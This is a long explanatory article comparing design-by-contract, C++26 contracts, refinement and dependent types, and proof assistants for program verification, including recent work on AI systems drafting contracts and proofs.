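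Meyer proposes "vibe-contracting" alongside vibe coding, the practice of having an AI generate programs from informal requests. The AI drafts contracts and loop invariants as well as code, a person contributes judgement, and a verifier such as Dafny or Eiffel's AutoProof checks whether code and contract agree. Meyer doesn't expect the first draft to succeed. In his account, people on real verification projects specify a little, implement a little, try to prove it, and then correct the code, the contract or both. This resembles ordinary debugging, with failed proofs in place of failed tests. He most wants to delegate the invariants, since many people find them daunting and a wrong one does little harm because its proof obligations fail. *SCHWARZ*, published in August 2026, divides the work in the same way for C and Rust. An AI agent proposes annotations and intermediate lemmas, and only the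 checker can accept them.

Meyer gave a talk on the subject for the Association for Computing Machinery on 7 May 2026. The audience questions in *Questions and answers on AI and verification* (Meyer, 2026) include whether enough training data exists for AI to draft formal specifications well, and what role tests would keep if the industry moved to contracts.

Drafting the contract is riskier than drafting the invariant, because a verifier can't detect a contract that the code satisfies but nobody wanted. Meyer acknowledges that an AI can now hallucinate the specification as well as the program. His arithmetic for programs therefore also applies to contracts. If an AI writes 1,000 contracts and each is 99.9% likely to match what its user meant, the chance that all of them do is again about 37%, even if every proof succeeds.

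## The case for checking contracts while the program runs

Programmers can also use contracts without proving anything, by having the program test each clause as it runs. Eiffel has worked this way since the 1980s. A bank account in Eiffel could look like this:

```eiffel
class ACCOUNT
feature
    balance: INTEGER

    withdraw (amount: INTEGER)
        require
            positive: amount > 0
            enough: amount <= balance
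        do
            balance := balance - amount
        ensure
            taken: balance = old balance - amount
        end
invariant
    never_negative: balance >= 0
end
```

### Obligations and benefits

Meyer compared a call to a business contract, in which each side has obligations and benefits. The caller of `withdraw` must pass a positive amount no larger than the balance. In return, the supplier, here the class `ACCOUNT`, guarantees that the balance will fall by exactly that amount, but it doesn't have to handle any other amount. Meyer opposed "defensive" code that tests the precondition again inside the body, because it adds complexity and makes it unclear which side is responsible for the test.

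The last clause is a *class invariant*, a condition that every object of the class must satisfy between calls. A method may break the invariant while running, but must restore it before returning. Without the invariant, the programmer would have to repeat `balance >= 0` in the contract of every method.

If the contract is right, the kind of clause that fails shows where the bug is. A failed precondition means a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition or invariant means a bug in the class. For example, if a payment screen passes the amount −50 and nothing checks it, the balance rises by 50 and nobody may notice until an audit. Checking the contract stops the program at the call, and the failed precondition, labelled `positive`, shows that the bug is in the payment screen.

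### Contracts in subclasses

A variable of type `ACCOUNT` may hold an object of a subclass with its own version of `withdraw`. A caller that knows only about `ACCOUNT` can meet only that class's precondition. A subclass may therefore weaken a precondition but not strengthen it, and may strengthen a postcondition but not weaken it. For example, a subclass that keeps a log could redefine the method like this:

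```eiffel
withdraw (amount: INTEGER)
    require else
        nothing_asked: amount = 0
    do
        ...
    ensure then
        logged: entries = old entries + 1
    end
```

Eiffel joins the `require else` clause to the inherited precondition with "or", so this version accepts everything `ACCOUNT` accepts, and zero as well. It joins the `ensure then` clause to the inherited postcondition with "and", so the balance must still fall by the right amount and the log must gain an entry. An extra "or" can only loosen a condition and an extra "and" can only tighten it, so the syntax enforces the rule. Without the rule, a subclass could refuse amounts above 100, and code that had correctly checked the balance before withdrawing 200 would fail.

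Subclasses also inherit the invariant, which can rule out a design that seems natural. A subclass for accounts with an overdraft limit of 500 could legally weaken the precondition to allow larger withdrawals, but the first overdraft would violate `never_negative`. To allow overdrafts, the designer would have to remove that invariant from `ACCOUNT`, although existing callers may rely on it.

### Turning clauses into code

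To check `withdraw`, the compiler adds code before the body that tests the precondition and saves the balance in a hidden variable. Code added after the body tests the postcondition against the saved value and then tests the invariant. Saving one integer takes almost no time or memory. Saving an array means copying all of it, because a saved reference would point to the array's new contents.

A quantifier over a finite range becomes a loop. For `max_of`, the checks amount to roughly this:

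```c
int checked_max_of(const int *a, int n) {
    check(n > 0);
    int r = max_of(a, n), found = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        check(a[i] <= r);
        if (a[i] == r) found = 1;
    }
    check(found);
    return r;
}
```

Frama-C's E-ACSL tool generates such code from ACSL contracts. Every quantified variable needs finite bounds, such as `0 <= i < n`, so the tool can't run a clause about all integers. It also can't run axioms or logical functions that have no computable definition. ACSL's integers have no size limit, so the tool switches to a library for arbitrarily large integers where a C integer might overflow. To test `\valid_read`, it has to track the program's allocated memory, which can slow the program considerably.

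The tool has long skipped `assigns` clauses and issued a warning. Checking `assigns \nothing` would mean monitoring every write or comparing all of memory before and after the call. As a result, Prevosto's version of `max_of` that erases the array would pass every check above.

### What the checks cost

Binary search over a sorted array of 1,000,000 elements takes about 20 comparisons, since each step halves the range and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Checking the precondition that the array is sorted means comparing each element with the next, which takes 999,999 comparisons, about 50,000 times as many as the search. *Contracts for C++* (Berne, Doumler and colleagues, 2025) gives this precondition as an example of one that a program can't check within the function's promised running time.

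The wording of a clause also affects how much work it takes to check at run time. "Every element is at most every later element" is logically equivalent to comparing neighbours and can be easier to use in a proof, but executing it literally on a million elements takes 499,999,500,000 comparisons.

A programmer can avoid most of this overhead by checking the order once, when the program builds the array. The postcondition is often quick to check too. If the search returns a position, one comparison confirms that the value is there, and only the answer "not present" requires a pass through the whole array. Eiffel programmers can also choose which kinds of clause to check, and a common compromise is to check only preconditions in the released program.

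Many useful preconditions take only a comparison or two to check. The best evidence of how much such checks slow programs at scale comes from bounds checks in the C++ standard library, which test, for example, that an index lies inside a vector. *C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that Apple and Google run these checks across hundreds of millions of lines of code, with an average performance loss of 0.3%. At Google, they have led to fixes for over 1,000 bugs and cut the rate of crashes from invalid memory access by 30%. Only five services opted out entirely. But a few library authors wrote these checks for everyone, so the figures don't show what ordinary programmers would gain from writing contracts for their own functions.

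### Contracts in C++26

C++26, the next version of the C++ standard, is due to include contracts as part of the language:

```cpp
int f(int x)
    pre(x > 0)
    post(r : r > 0);
```

There is also `contract_assert`, for conditions inside a function body. In the design by Berne and colleagues, a program can evaluate each clause in one of four modes:

| Mode | Tests the clause? | If the clause fails |
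|---|---|---|
| ignore | No | The program continues, unaware of the failure |
| observe | Yes | The program calls a handler and then continues |
| enforce | Yes | The program calls a handler and then stops |
| quick-enforce | Yes | The program stops immediately |

The handler is a function that can, for example, log the failure. Each compiler maker decides how users select a mode, most likely through a compiler option. Berne and colleagues recommend "enforce" as the default. "Observe" suits old code, where a mistaken contract shouldn't stop a working system.

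C++26 has no class invariants and no equivalent of `old`, so a programmer can't directly write the postcondition of `withdraw`. It also excludes contracts on virtual functions, which subclasses can replace. According to Sutter's *Trip report* (2026), the committee added such contracts to the C++29 draft in June 2026. Berne and colleagues had already rejected Eiffel's automatic inheritance of contracts for any such extension. Under their principle, a call is subject to the contracts of both the function the caller named and the function that runs, and the programmer has to keep the two consistent.

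C++26 is still awaiting approval. The committee voted contracts into the draft in February 2025 by 100 to 14, with 12 abstentions, and approved the finished draft in March 2026 by 114 to 12, with 3 abstentions. National standards bodies then voted the draft down, mostly over contracts, although every earlier C++ standard had passed this ballot unanimously. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, reports that five of these bodies raised concerns about contracts for the first time in this ballot. In November the committee declined to remove contracts, extended them, and voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to send the draft out for a second ballot. Dargo (2026), in *Trip report*, found people at a C++ conference in Berlin optimistic about that ballot, but also heard from the committee's convener that C++26 had come close to being cancelled.

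*Contracts make C++ less safe* (Spicer, Voutilainen and Garcia Sanchez, 2025) raises what is probably the most serious technical objection. Suppose a shared header file defines a function `f` that contains `contract_assert(x > 0)`. A library calls `f(0)`, and its developers compile it with "quick-enforce" so that the mistake will stop the program. A customer includes the same header but compiles with "ignore". Both compilations may produce a copy of `f`, and the finished program may use the customer's copy for both, which removes the library's check without warning. This can happen with any inline function or template that contains a contract and is defined in a header.

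The November extension partly addresses this by letting a programmer write `pre<std::contracts::controls::enforced>(x > 0)`. The program will then never continue past a violation of that clause, whatever modes apply elsewhere. How clauses without the label behave still depends on how each part of the program was compiled.

Another weakness is that a C++ clause is ordinary code and can contain bugs. `pre(*p > 0)` dereferences `p`, so if `p` is null the check has undefined behaviour. A clause that changes a variable may do so once, many times or not at all, so Berne and colleagues discourage such clauses. In *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, Neațu (2026) adds that the different modes may be hard to teach and suggests postponing the feature.

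Falco, Voutilainen and colleagues (2026) urged national bodies to vote no in *Returning C++26 for the Evaluation It Skipped*. They object that contracts lack deployment experience and that the committee counted votes without recording how it answered its critics. The second complaint is about procedure more than lack of support. In a February 2025 poll they cite, 17 people favoured removing contracts and 60 opposed it.

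D and Ada also have contracts that can be checked at run time. In D, `in (n > 0)` is a precondition. *Contracts, Undefined Behavior, and Defensive Programming*, a post on the D forum, points out that D's specification lets the compiler assume an assertion is true and optimise accordingly, so a false assertion can cause new errors in a build that doesn't check it. C++26 deliberately has no such "assume" mode. In Ada, programmers can run the same contracts that GNATprove tries to prove for SPARK code.

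### Partial contracts and test oracles

The strongest argument for run-time checks is that each clause is useful on its own, whereas a proof can fail because one invariant is missing. A programmer who adds only `n > 0` to `max_of` gets a check on every later call and needs none of the five loop annotations. The check also runs in the compiled program on the real machine, so it doesn't depend on a solver or on a verifier's model of C's memory.

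Contracts can also serve as *test oracles*, which are ways to tell whether a test's output is correct. Normally somebody has to work out the expected output for each input. With a contract, a tool can generate random arrays, call `max_of` on them and check each result against the postcondition.

Choosing good inputs is still a problem. The faulty version of `max_of` that starts `m` at 0 fails only when every element is negative. Half of all 32-bit integers are negative, so one in eight random arrays of three elements exposes the bug. The chance that 100 such arrays all miss it is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million. With 50 elements, only one array in 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) exposes it, so random testing would almost certainly miss it.

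An oracle also can't catch errors that its clauses allow. The community guide wrocpp shows a C++ division function with the postcondition `r * b == a || a % b != 0`. For 7 divided by 2, `a % b != 0` is true, so the check would accept any result.

### Contracts for AI agents

Two papers from 2026 use contracts to guide AI models, but neither relies on executable clauses. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent writes better tests if it first writes each function's preconditions and postconditions in English. They took 90 bugs that Google had fixed and gave the agent the corrected code without its existing tests. One version of the agent wrote tests directly, while the other wrote the contracts first. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. A bug counted as detected if the new tests passed on the corrected code but failed on the faulty code.

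| Runs per bug | Direct | Contracts first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% | 41.1% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 49.4% | 56.6% | 0.057 |
| 5 | 53.4% | 63.2% | 0.035 |

The difference was not statistically significant for one run. Over five runs, the contracts-first agent found 12 bugs that the other agent missed, and missed 3 that the other agent found. Writing contracts also used 38% more tokens. The extra tokens don't seem to explain the whole gain, since three runs with contracts detected 56.6% of the bugs, while four runs without them detected 51.8% using about as many tokens (195 million against 202 million).

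The agent found the bug in 55% of runs where its contract covered the violated condition, and in 19% of the others. Part of this gap may exist because some bugs are easier both to describe and to catch. In 110 runs the contract covered the condition but the tests missed the bug, most often because the inputs were too simple or the agent never tested the relevant case. A larger limitation is that the agent derived its contracts from corrected code. A programmer looking for unknown bugs would have to give the agent the faulty code, and the agent might write the fault into the contract.

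*VibeContract* (Wang, 2026) proposes that an AI split a request into tasks and draft a contract for each. A developer approves the contracts, and the AI then writes code and tests from them. The paper gives one worked example and no measured comparison. Asked to build a cash machine program in Java, GPT-5.2 Instant wrote an `Account` class that accepted any opening balance, including negative ones. After it drafted four preconditions and four postconditions for the constructor, its new version rejected negative and infinite balances, empty account numbers and PINs outside 0 to 9999.

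However, one of the preconditions is wrong. It reads `this.balance >= 0`, which refers to the new object's field instead of the balance the caller passed in. Java sets that field to zero before the constructor's body runs, so the condition is always true. Wang checked all the contracts by hand and judged them correct. The generated code happens to test the right variable, but the mistake shows how easily a reviewer can approve a precondition that has no effect.

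The new constructor also enforces its preconditions with ordinary `if` statements that throw exceptions. Meyer opposed this defensive style, though it is sensible for data typed in by users. Berne and colleagues insist on ordinary code for input validation, because a build can switch contract checks off. Wang leaves run-time checking of the contracts themselves to a future tool.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

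Run-time checks cover only the inputs a program receives. Advocates argue that checks left on after release cover every input users supply, including those no tester thought of, and can stop the program before a wrong result spreads.

The strength of this reply depends on what happens when the program stops. A web service can often restart within seconds, although an attacker who finds an input that violates a contract could keep crashing it. For a flight controller, stopping may be as dangerous as using the wrong value, so its developers need to know before take-off that no contract clause will fail.

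A team can also combine the two methods by checking at run time only the contracts it hasn't proved. If a verifier proves that the array is sorted before every call to the binary search, the program can skip the 999,999 comparisons.

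## The case for putting more into types

Some people would move most of what contracts express into types, because the compiler checks types every time it builds the program. A contract is proved only if someone runs the verifier, and a run-time check finds a violation only if an input causes one. A team can neglect to run the verifier or to test with such inputs. *Practical Range Refinement Types with Inference* (Aebi and Furia, 2026) repeats a description of type systems as "the world's most successful formal method".

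### Ranges and null pointers

Many contract clauses restrict a single value. In Ada a programmer can state such a restriction once, in a type:

```ada
type Cell is range 0 .. 9;
type Int_Ref is not null access all Integer;

procedure Store (P : Int_Ref; I : Cell);
```

Types can limit the parameter `I` to values from 0 to 9 and prevent the parameter `P` from being null. In C, every function with such parameters would need its own `requires` clauses. Yannick Moy, a SPARK developer, writes in AdaCore's *Studies of Contracts in Practice* (2014) that contracts take much more work in C or Java, which lack these types. Such types could remove many clauses, since about three quarters of those in one sample of C# projects checked only that data was present.

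Ada doesn't check all of this at compile time. If the program computes a value for `I` while running, Ada checks the range then and raises an exception if the value is out of range, unless a tool such as GNATprove has proved that the check always succeeds. Rust is stricter about null. An ordinary Rust reference is never null, and a value that may be absent has a different type, `Option`, which the programmer has to unpack before using the value.

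### Ownership in place of separation clauses

Frade's function that writes 10 to `*a` and 20 to `*b` needed the precondition `a != b`. In Rust it needs no such clause:

```rust
fn set_both(a: &mut i32, b: &mut i32) {
    *a = 10;
    *b = 20;
}

set_both(&mut x, &mut y);   // compiles
set_both(&mut x, &mut x);   // error: two mutable references to x
```

The compiler rejects the second call because Rust allows either one mutable reference to a value at a time or any number of read-only ones.

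Wayne gives an example of why this matters for proofs. A program sets `a` to true and `b` to false, calls `f(a)`, and asserts that `a` is still true. In many languages the assertion could fail because `f` changes `a`, because another thread does, or because `a` and `b` are two names for the same memory. If `f` is a safe Rust function that receives a read-only reference to `a`, the compiler has already ruled out all three.

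These rules can make Rust hard to learn. *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (Ferdowsi, 2023), a review of studies of Rust users, reports that people repeatedly cite the steep learning curve as a barrier to adopting the language. Ownership also controls which code may access memory but not which values are allowed, so an ordinary Rust vector still checks each index at run time and stops the program if the index is too large.

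### Subtyping as an implication

Refinement types can move the index check to compile time. Lehmann, Geller and colleagues (2022), in *Flux*, add them to Rust through a compiler plug-in. Their type for reading a vector element is:

```rust
fn get(self: &RVec<T>[@n], idx: usize{v: v < n}) -> &T;
```

Here `n` is the vector's length. `usize` is an unsigned integer type, so the condition in braces limits the index to 0 through n − 1.

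The checker has to decide whether a value of one type fits where the program expects another. If both types refine the same base type, the first fits when its condition implies the second's. In the loop of `max_of`, `i` lies between 1 and n − 1, and reading `a[i]` requires an index between 0 and n − 1. The checker sends an SMT solver this formula:

∀ v, n. (1 ≤ v ∧ v < n) ⇒ (0 ≤ v ∧ v < n)

No numbers make the left side true and the right side false, so the read is safe. If the loop condition were `i <= n`, the left side would allow v = n = 3, which means reading `a[3]` in a three-element array. The checker would then report an error.

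### Why the checker can infer some loop facts

So far this resembles what WP does, except that with WP the programmer had to supply the range of `i` as a loop invariant. Many refinement type checkers can infer it because they consider only a limited set of simple conditions. Refinement types restricted this way are called *liquid types*, short for "logically qualified". *Liquid Intersection Types* (2015) explains that the restriction is needed because no algorithm could always check types with arbitrary conditions, let alone infer them.

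Suppose the candidates for `i` in `max_of` are 0 ≤ i, i < n and i ≤ n. The checker starts with all three and discards those that fail:

1. Before the first pass, i = 1 and n > 0. The candidate i < n fails when n = 1, so the checker drops it.
2. A pass begins with 0 ≤ i, i ≤ n and the loop condition i < n. After `i++`, the new value is still at least 0 and at most n, so both remaining candidates survive.

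The result is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. Inside the loop, the condition i < n narrows this to 0 ≤ i < n, the range that `a[i]` needs. The search always ends because there are finitely many candidates and each round either removes one or stops.

Aebi and Furia's system, RANGER, uses a shortcut to bound `i`. It uses the solver to check whether `i + 1 ≥ i`, infers that `i` never falls below its starting value, and takes the upper bound from the loop condition.

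Types can also express facts about a whole collection without quantifiers. A contract needs a quantifier over all positions to state that every element is positive. Flux puts this condition in the element type, `RVec<i32{v: v > 0}>`, so the checker only has to find a condition on one value.

Lehmann and colleagues compared Flux with Prusti, a contract verifier for Rust, on seven vector programs and four modules of a sandboxing library, about 900 lines in all:

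| | Flux | Prusti |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of function specifications | 145 | 315 |
| Lines of loop invariants | 0 | 88 |
| Checking time | 7 seconds | 247 seconds |

One program, a Fourier transform, accounts for 167 of Prusti's 247 seconds, but Flux was at least ten times faster on the other vector programs too. The choice of task favours types, since the tools only had to prove that the vector programs make no out-of-range accesses. Prusti can also prove that a function sorts its input, which Flux can't express.

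RANGER needed no annotations inside function bodies in 14 small programs, and it rejected all 17 functions that contained bugs. However, Aebi and Furia wrote four of the programs themselves to demonstrate the system.

### What a decidable logic leaves out

A logic is *decidable* if some algorithm can determine whether any formula in it is valid. Liquid types mostly rely on a decidable logic of integer comparisons, addition and multiplication by constants, without quantifiers. Multiplying two variables falls outside this logic, though solvers can still handle some such formulas. For example, if b = 2, a × b > 0 becomes a + a > 0. But *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (Gamboa, Reese and colleagues, 2025) notes that liquid type tools accept conditions outside the decidable logic without telling programmers which ones may cause trouble.

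Decidable checking can also be slow. *LWeb* (2019) describes a large security proof in Liquid Haskell, the most mature liquid type checker, and names unpredictable checking time as the main disadvantage. Joining two conditions with a comma instead of "and" didn't change the program's meaning, but it made the code that the tool analyses grow exponentially.

When a property lies outside the logic, Liquid Haskell users can write the proof by hand, but they don't have *tactics*, the commands that build routine parts of a proof in Rocq and similar proof assistants.

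### `max_of`, clause by clause

With Flux, the type of `max_of` could be:

```rust
#[flux::sig(fn(&RVec<i32>{v: v > 0}) -> i32)]
fn max_of(a: &RVec<i32>) -> i32
```

Here `v` is the vector's length. The clauses of the ACSL contract fare as follows:

| Clause | Can it become a type? |
|---|---|
| `requires n > 0` | Yes, as a condition on the length |
| `requires \valid_read(...)` | Yes, through Rust's read-only reference |
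| `assigns \nothing` | For the array, yes. The function could still change a global counter of a kind that Rust lets threads share |
| `Member`: some element equals the result | Indirectly, in some systems |
| `Upper`: no element exceeds the result | Not in Flux |

`Member` can become a type in systems that let a function's type range over conditions. *Executable Refinement Types* (2014) mentions a list maximum with such a type. If every element is prime, the result is prime, and the same holds for any other condition. This guarantee is equivalent to `Member`. If the result is one of the elements, it has every property they all share. Conversely, "occurs in this list" is a property all the elements share, so the result must have it too. But a function that always returns the first element also has this type.

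`Upper` is harder because it relates the result to every element. Partway through the loop, only the first i elements are known to be at most `m`, but Flux's element type applies to the whole vector. The types also don't require the function to finish, since Rust accepts an infinite loop as the body of a function that should return an integer.

Aebi and Furia's paper includes a similar function, `maxPos`, which returns the largest non-negative element, or zero if every element is negative. Its return type specifies only that the result is at least zero, so a body that always returns zero would type-check.

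### Dependent types and proofs

A *dependent type* can refer to any value in the program. For example, the type of a matrix multiplication can require that the first matrix has as many columns as the second has rows. Code that breaks this rule won't compile, but a function that returns a matrix of zeros with the right dimensions will. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, therefore goes too far when it argues that this check means the ambiguity in a request to a language model is "completely neutralized".

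To exclude such functions, the type has to include the full postcondition. Dependent types allow this, quantifiers included. In Lean:

```lean
def maxOf (a : List Int) (h : a ≠ []) :
    { m : Int // m ∈ a ∧ ∀ x ∈ a, x ≤ m }
```

The function must return the maximum together with a proof of the property that the earlier Lean example stated as a separate theorem. This relies on the *Curry–Howard correspondence*, under which a type can represent a theorem and a value of that type is a proof of it. The compiler checks the proof, but no algorithm can find one in every case, so somebody has to write it or direct the search. A language whose types can express any theorem therefore needs the tools of a proof assistant.

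Even small facts can require such work. For variables n and m, Lean doesn't automatically accept a vector of length n + m where the program expects length m + n, so the programmer has to prove that the lengths are equal. Flux leaves such arithmetic to the solver. Tweag (2025), a company that works on Liquid Haskell, argues that the tool takes considerably less effort than dependent types, which often require heavy refactoring. Swierstra and Cockx (2026), who interviewed users of Agda, Rocq and Lean, write that dependently typed languages still serve niche communities.

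### Studies of people using refinement types

Gamboa, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *User-driven Design and Evaluation of Liquid Types in Java*, tested their LiquidJava tool on 30 Java programmers, most of whom knew little or nothing about refinement types. Before any explanation, 87% correctly used a refined variable and 97% a refined method, but only 47% understood a class whose annotations restricted the order of method calls. After watching a four-minute video, all 30 could annotate such a class, though only 43% gave a fully correct annotation for class fields.

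Participants also looked for bugs, with half of them using LiquidJava on each program. One program called the methods of Java's `Socket` class, which handles network connections, in the wrong order. All 15 participants using LiquidJava found the mistake, compared with one of the 15 using plain Java, although only seven of the LiquidJava users fixed it fully correctly. In a second program everyone found and fixed the bug, but LiquidJava users were faster. All 30 participants said they would use LiquidJava in their projects, which is weak evidence because they said it to an interviewer after a single session.

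The 2025 study of Liquid Haskell by Gamboa and colleagues had less favourable results. They watched 12 newcomers work through a tutorial and implement a queue, and interviewed seven experienced users about their own projects. Of the 19 participants, 12 said they had to change how they wrote Haskell to suit the checker. Several newcomers wrote postconditions that were too weak, such as requiring only that removing an item make a queue shorter, rather than exactly one item shorter. The researchers dropped a planned exercise on finding a complex invariant after it took pilot participants more than 30 minutes.

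Experienced users still had difficulties. All seven had trouble with error messages, and one complained of messages like "5 is not less than 4". Another recalled a proof that took about five hours to check. A third added a definition that made every property in the program pass, then discovered that the definition had introduced a contradiction.

The two studies are compatible because their participants did different work. The LiquidJava tasks were short, and in the bug-finding tasks someone else had already written the annotations. The Liquid Haskell users had to work out properties and repair failed proofs. The second study had 19 participants, enough to identify obstacles but too few to measure how common they are. Together, the studies suggest that refinement types are easiest to use for simple conditions, especially at the boundary of a library.

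### Relations between values and changes of state

Contract advocates reply that types describe values one at a time, while much of what a function does is relate values to each other or change them. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, Flux can prove that two non-negative numbers are still non-negative after a call to Rust's `swap`, using only the function's ordinary type. But a `swap` that did nothing would have the same type, and the ACSL contract for `swap` rules it out.

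Another case is the bank withdrawal from Schiller, where only the contract gives the new balance. A type can also require that the account is open, and an *effect system* can list the exceptions that the method might throw. A contract can express when the method throws them, which effect systems typically can't.

Advocates of types can answer that some systems do track changes. In Flux, a function that adds one to a number has this signature:

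```rust
#[flux::sig(fn(x: &strg i32[@n]) ensures *x: i32[n + 1])]
fn incr(x: &mut i32) { *x += 1; }
```

`&strg` marks a reference whose type may change during the call, and the `ensures` clause relates the new value to the old one, as a postcondition would. LiquidJava similarly gives a method a `from` state and a `to` state. `connect`, for example, changes a socket's state from "bound" to "connected". With both notations, the checker can still infer simple facts, but the programmer is again writing preconditions and postconditions.

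Tracking state also depends on knowing which variables refer to the same object. If two Java variables refer to one socket and the program closes it through the first, a type that still describes the second as connected is wrong. Rust's ownership rules prevent this mistake. Java has no such rules, and *Latte* (2023) proposes annotations that track shared references, partly so that LiquidJava can better handle objects that change. The proposal covers only a core of Java, which doesn't yet include `while` loops.

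## The case for going straight to a proof assistant

Automatic verifiers became popular partly because writing proofs in a proof assistant took people so long. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved it correct in Isabelle. In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for every line of C. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Most teams could expect their bugs to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them.

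Kleppmann expects AI to reverse this. Language models already write proof scripts with an expert's guidance, and he thinks they will soon do so without it. An invalid proof does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Programmers could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they no longer read the machine code that compilers produce. The hard part would be writing the specification, but Kleppmann considers that much quicker than writing a proof.

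Leonardo de Moura makes a narrower argument, for Lean in particular. As Lean's chief architect, he has a stake in it, but he also created the Z3 solver. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but small code edits broke proofs about whole programs. He started Lean in 2013 to combine interactive and automatic proof. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura argues that AI should write both code and proofs in one language, with a small kernel checking every step. As a shortcut, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For `max_of`, this could be "sort the list and take the last element". The AI would write the fast loop and prove that it always gives the same answer as the slow program.

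An AI that can write Lean proofs can presumably also write loop invariants for WP or Dafny, so AI's ability to write proofs doesn't by itself favour proof assistants. Kleppmann's own list of tools includes F*, which sends most of its proof obligations to the solver Z3. But if AI does the proof work, the main argument for solvers, that they save human effort, is weaker. The choice then depends more on how well each tool guides an AI and how much it requires people to take on trust.

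### What an AI learns from a failed proof

De Moura objects that push-button solvers return only a pass or a fail, which gives an AI "nothing to learn from". In Lean, an AI sees the current goal and the available facts after every step.

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give an example from their work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. This Rust function computes a remainder without a division:

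```rust
const Q: u64 = 3329;
const R: u64 = 1_290_168;      // 2^32 / Q, rounded up

fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let k = (*x * R) >> 32;    // 0 if x < Q, otherwise 1
    *x = *x - k * Q;
}
```

For x = 5000, k is 1 and the result is 1671. A tool called Aeneas translates the function into Lean, where its specification is roughly:

```lean
theorem reduce.spec (x : U64) (h : x.val < 2 * Q.val) :
    reduce x {| r => r.val = x.val % Q.val |}
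```

If x is less than 2Q, the function succeeds and returns x modulo Q. One Lean command steps through the body and leaves three goals: the second multiplication doesn't overflow, the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and the result is right. Lean displays each goal with a named fact about every intermediate value. A second command proves all three.

Automatic verifiers also return more than a pass or a fail. WP names the clause it couldn't prove, as it did when `max_of` lacked an invariant, and a counterexample can hint at the missing fact. WP can also print the formula it sent to the solver, which lists hypotheses and a goal much as Lean does. An AI can add an assertion halfway through the code and rerun WP to narrow the problem down.

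De Moura's objection is fairer when the solver runs out of time. A timeout doesn't show which step was missing, and it may not show whether the formula is true or false. He adds that solver proofs often break after harmless edits. But a stuck proof in Lean doesn't show whether the goal is false either, whereas a counterexample shows that it is. De Moura himself praises Veil, a verifier for distributed protocols built on Lean, because it produces concrete runs that violate a property.

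### zlib in Lean

De Moura's main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. With little human guidance, Anthropic's Claude converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved a theorem that, with shorter names, reads:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
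    (h : data.size < 1024^3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Compressing any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte) and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. The size limit comes from the proof, not from zlib. Lean normally requires proof that a function terminates, and a common way to provide it is to add *fuel*, a counter that falls with each step and stops the function at zero. The proof then has to show that the fuel never runs out too early. De Moura explains that the limit bounds the fuel Claude used, and thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. The theorem doesn't cover larger files, though they may well work.

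The theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. The test suite excludes that, so the tests still matter.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a programmer describes testing a verified program by *fuzzing*, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the testing wouldn't know the code was verified. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

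One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes in size, and the program crashed when it tried to allocate that much memory.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then treats a 23-byte buffer as if it could hold 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, so reading a file into it can overwrite other memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this bug. No theorem about zlib could reveal it, because all proofs about compiled Lean programs assume that the runtime is correct. People write contracts for this kind of low-level code, and a precondition on the allocation function that n is at most 2⁶⁴ − 25 would have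 ruled out the faulty call.

### Accord and existing C code

The zlib experiment produced a new program, but many organisations want proofs about C code they already use. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes Accord, a system in which AI agents write contracts for C functions and prove them in Rocq.

One of their examples is `list_length`, which counts the elements of a linked list in an `int`. The first contract required a valid list and guaranteed that the function returns the list's length. The proof failed where the function increments the counter, because a list with more than 2,147,483,647 elements would overflow it. The contract needed another precondition, that the length fits in an `int`.

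That change created a problem for callers. The first contracts for adding and removing elements guaranteed only that the result was *some* valid list. Rocq could check proofs of both, but the contracts didn't limit the list's length. A program that creates a list, adds two numbers, removes one and asks for the length therefore couldn't establish the new precondition of `list_length`. The revised contracts specify that adding a value puts it in front of the old list, and that removing a value deletes its first occurrence. The caller can now work out that the length goes from 0 to 1, then to 2 and back to 1.

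A library often has no main program whose calls could expose such gaps. Accord therefore also produces an *interface protocol*, which lists the permitted sequences of calls and what each call establishes for the next. The agents have to prove that the contracts support this protocol.

Accord proved memory safety for all 259 functions selected from seven implementations, totalling 6,626 lines of C. The implementations included linked lists, search trees and industrial cryptographic code. The proofs and specifications run to 500,617 lines of Rocq, about 76 for each line of C. Human review took between 10 minutes and 8 hours per case, and less than 26 hours in total. One case, 360 lines of encryption code from the Contiki operating system, took 34 minutes to review. Researchers had earlier analysed that code with Frama-C.

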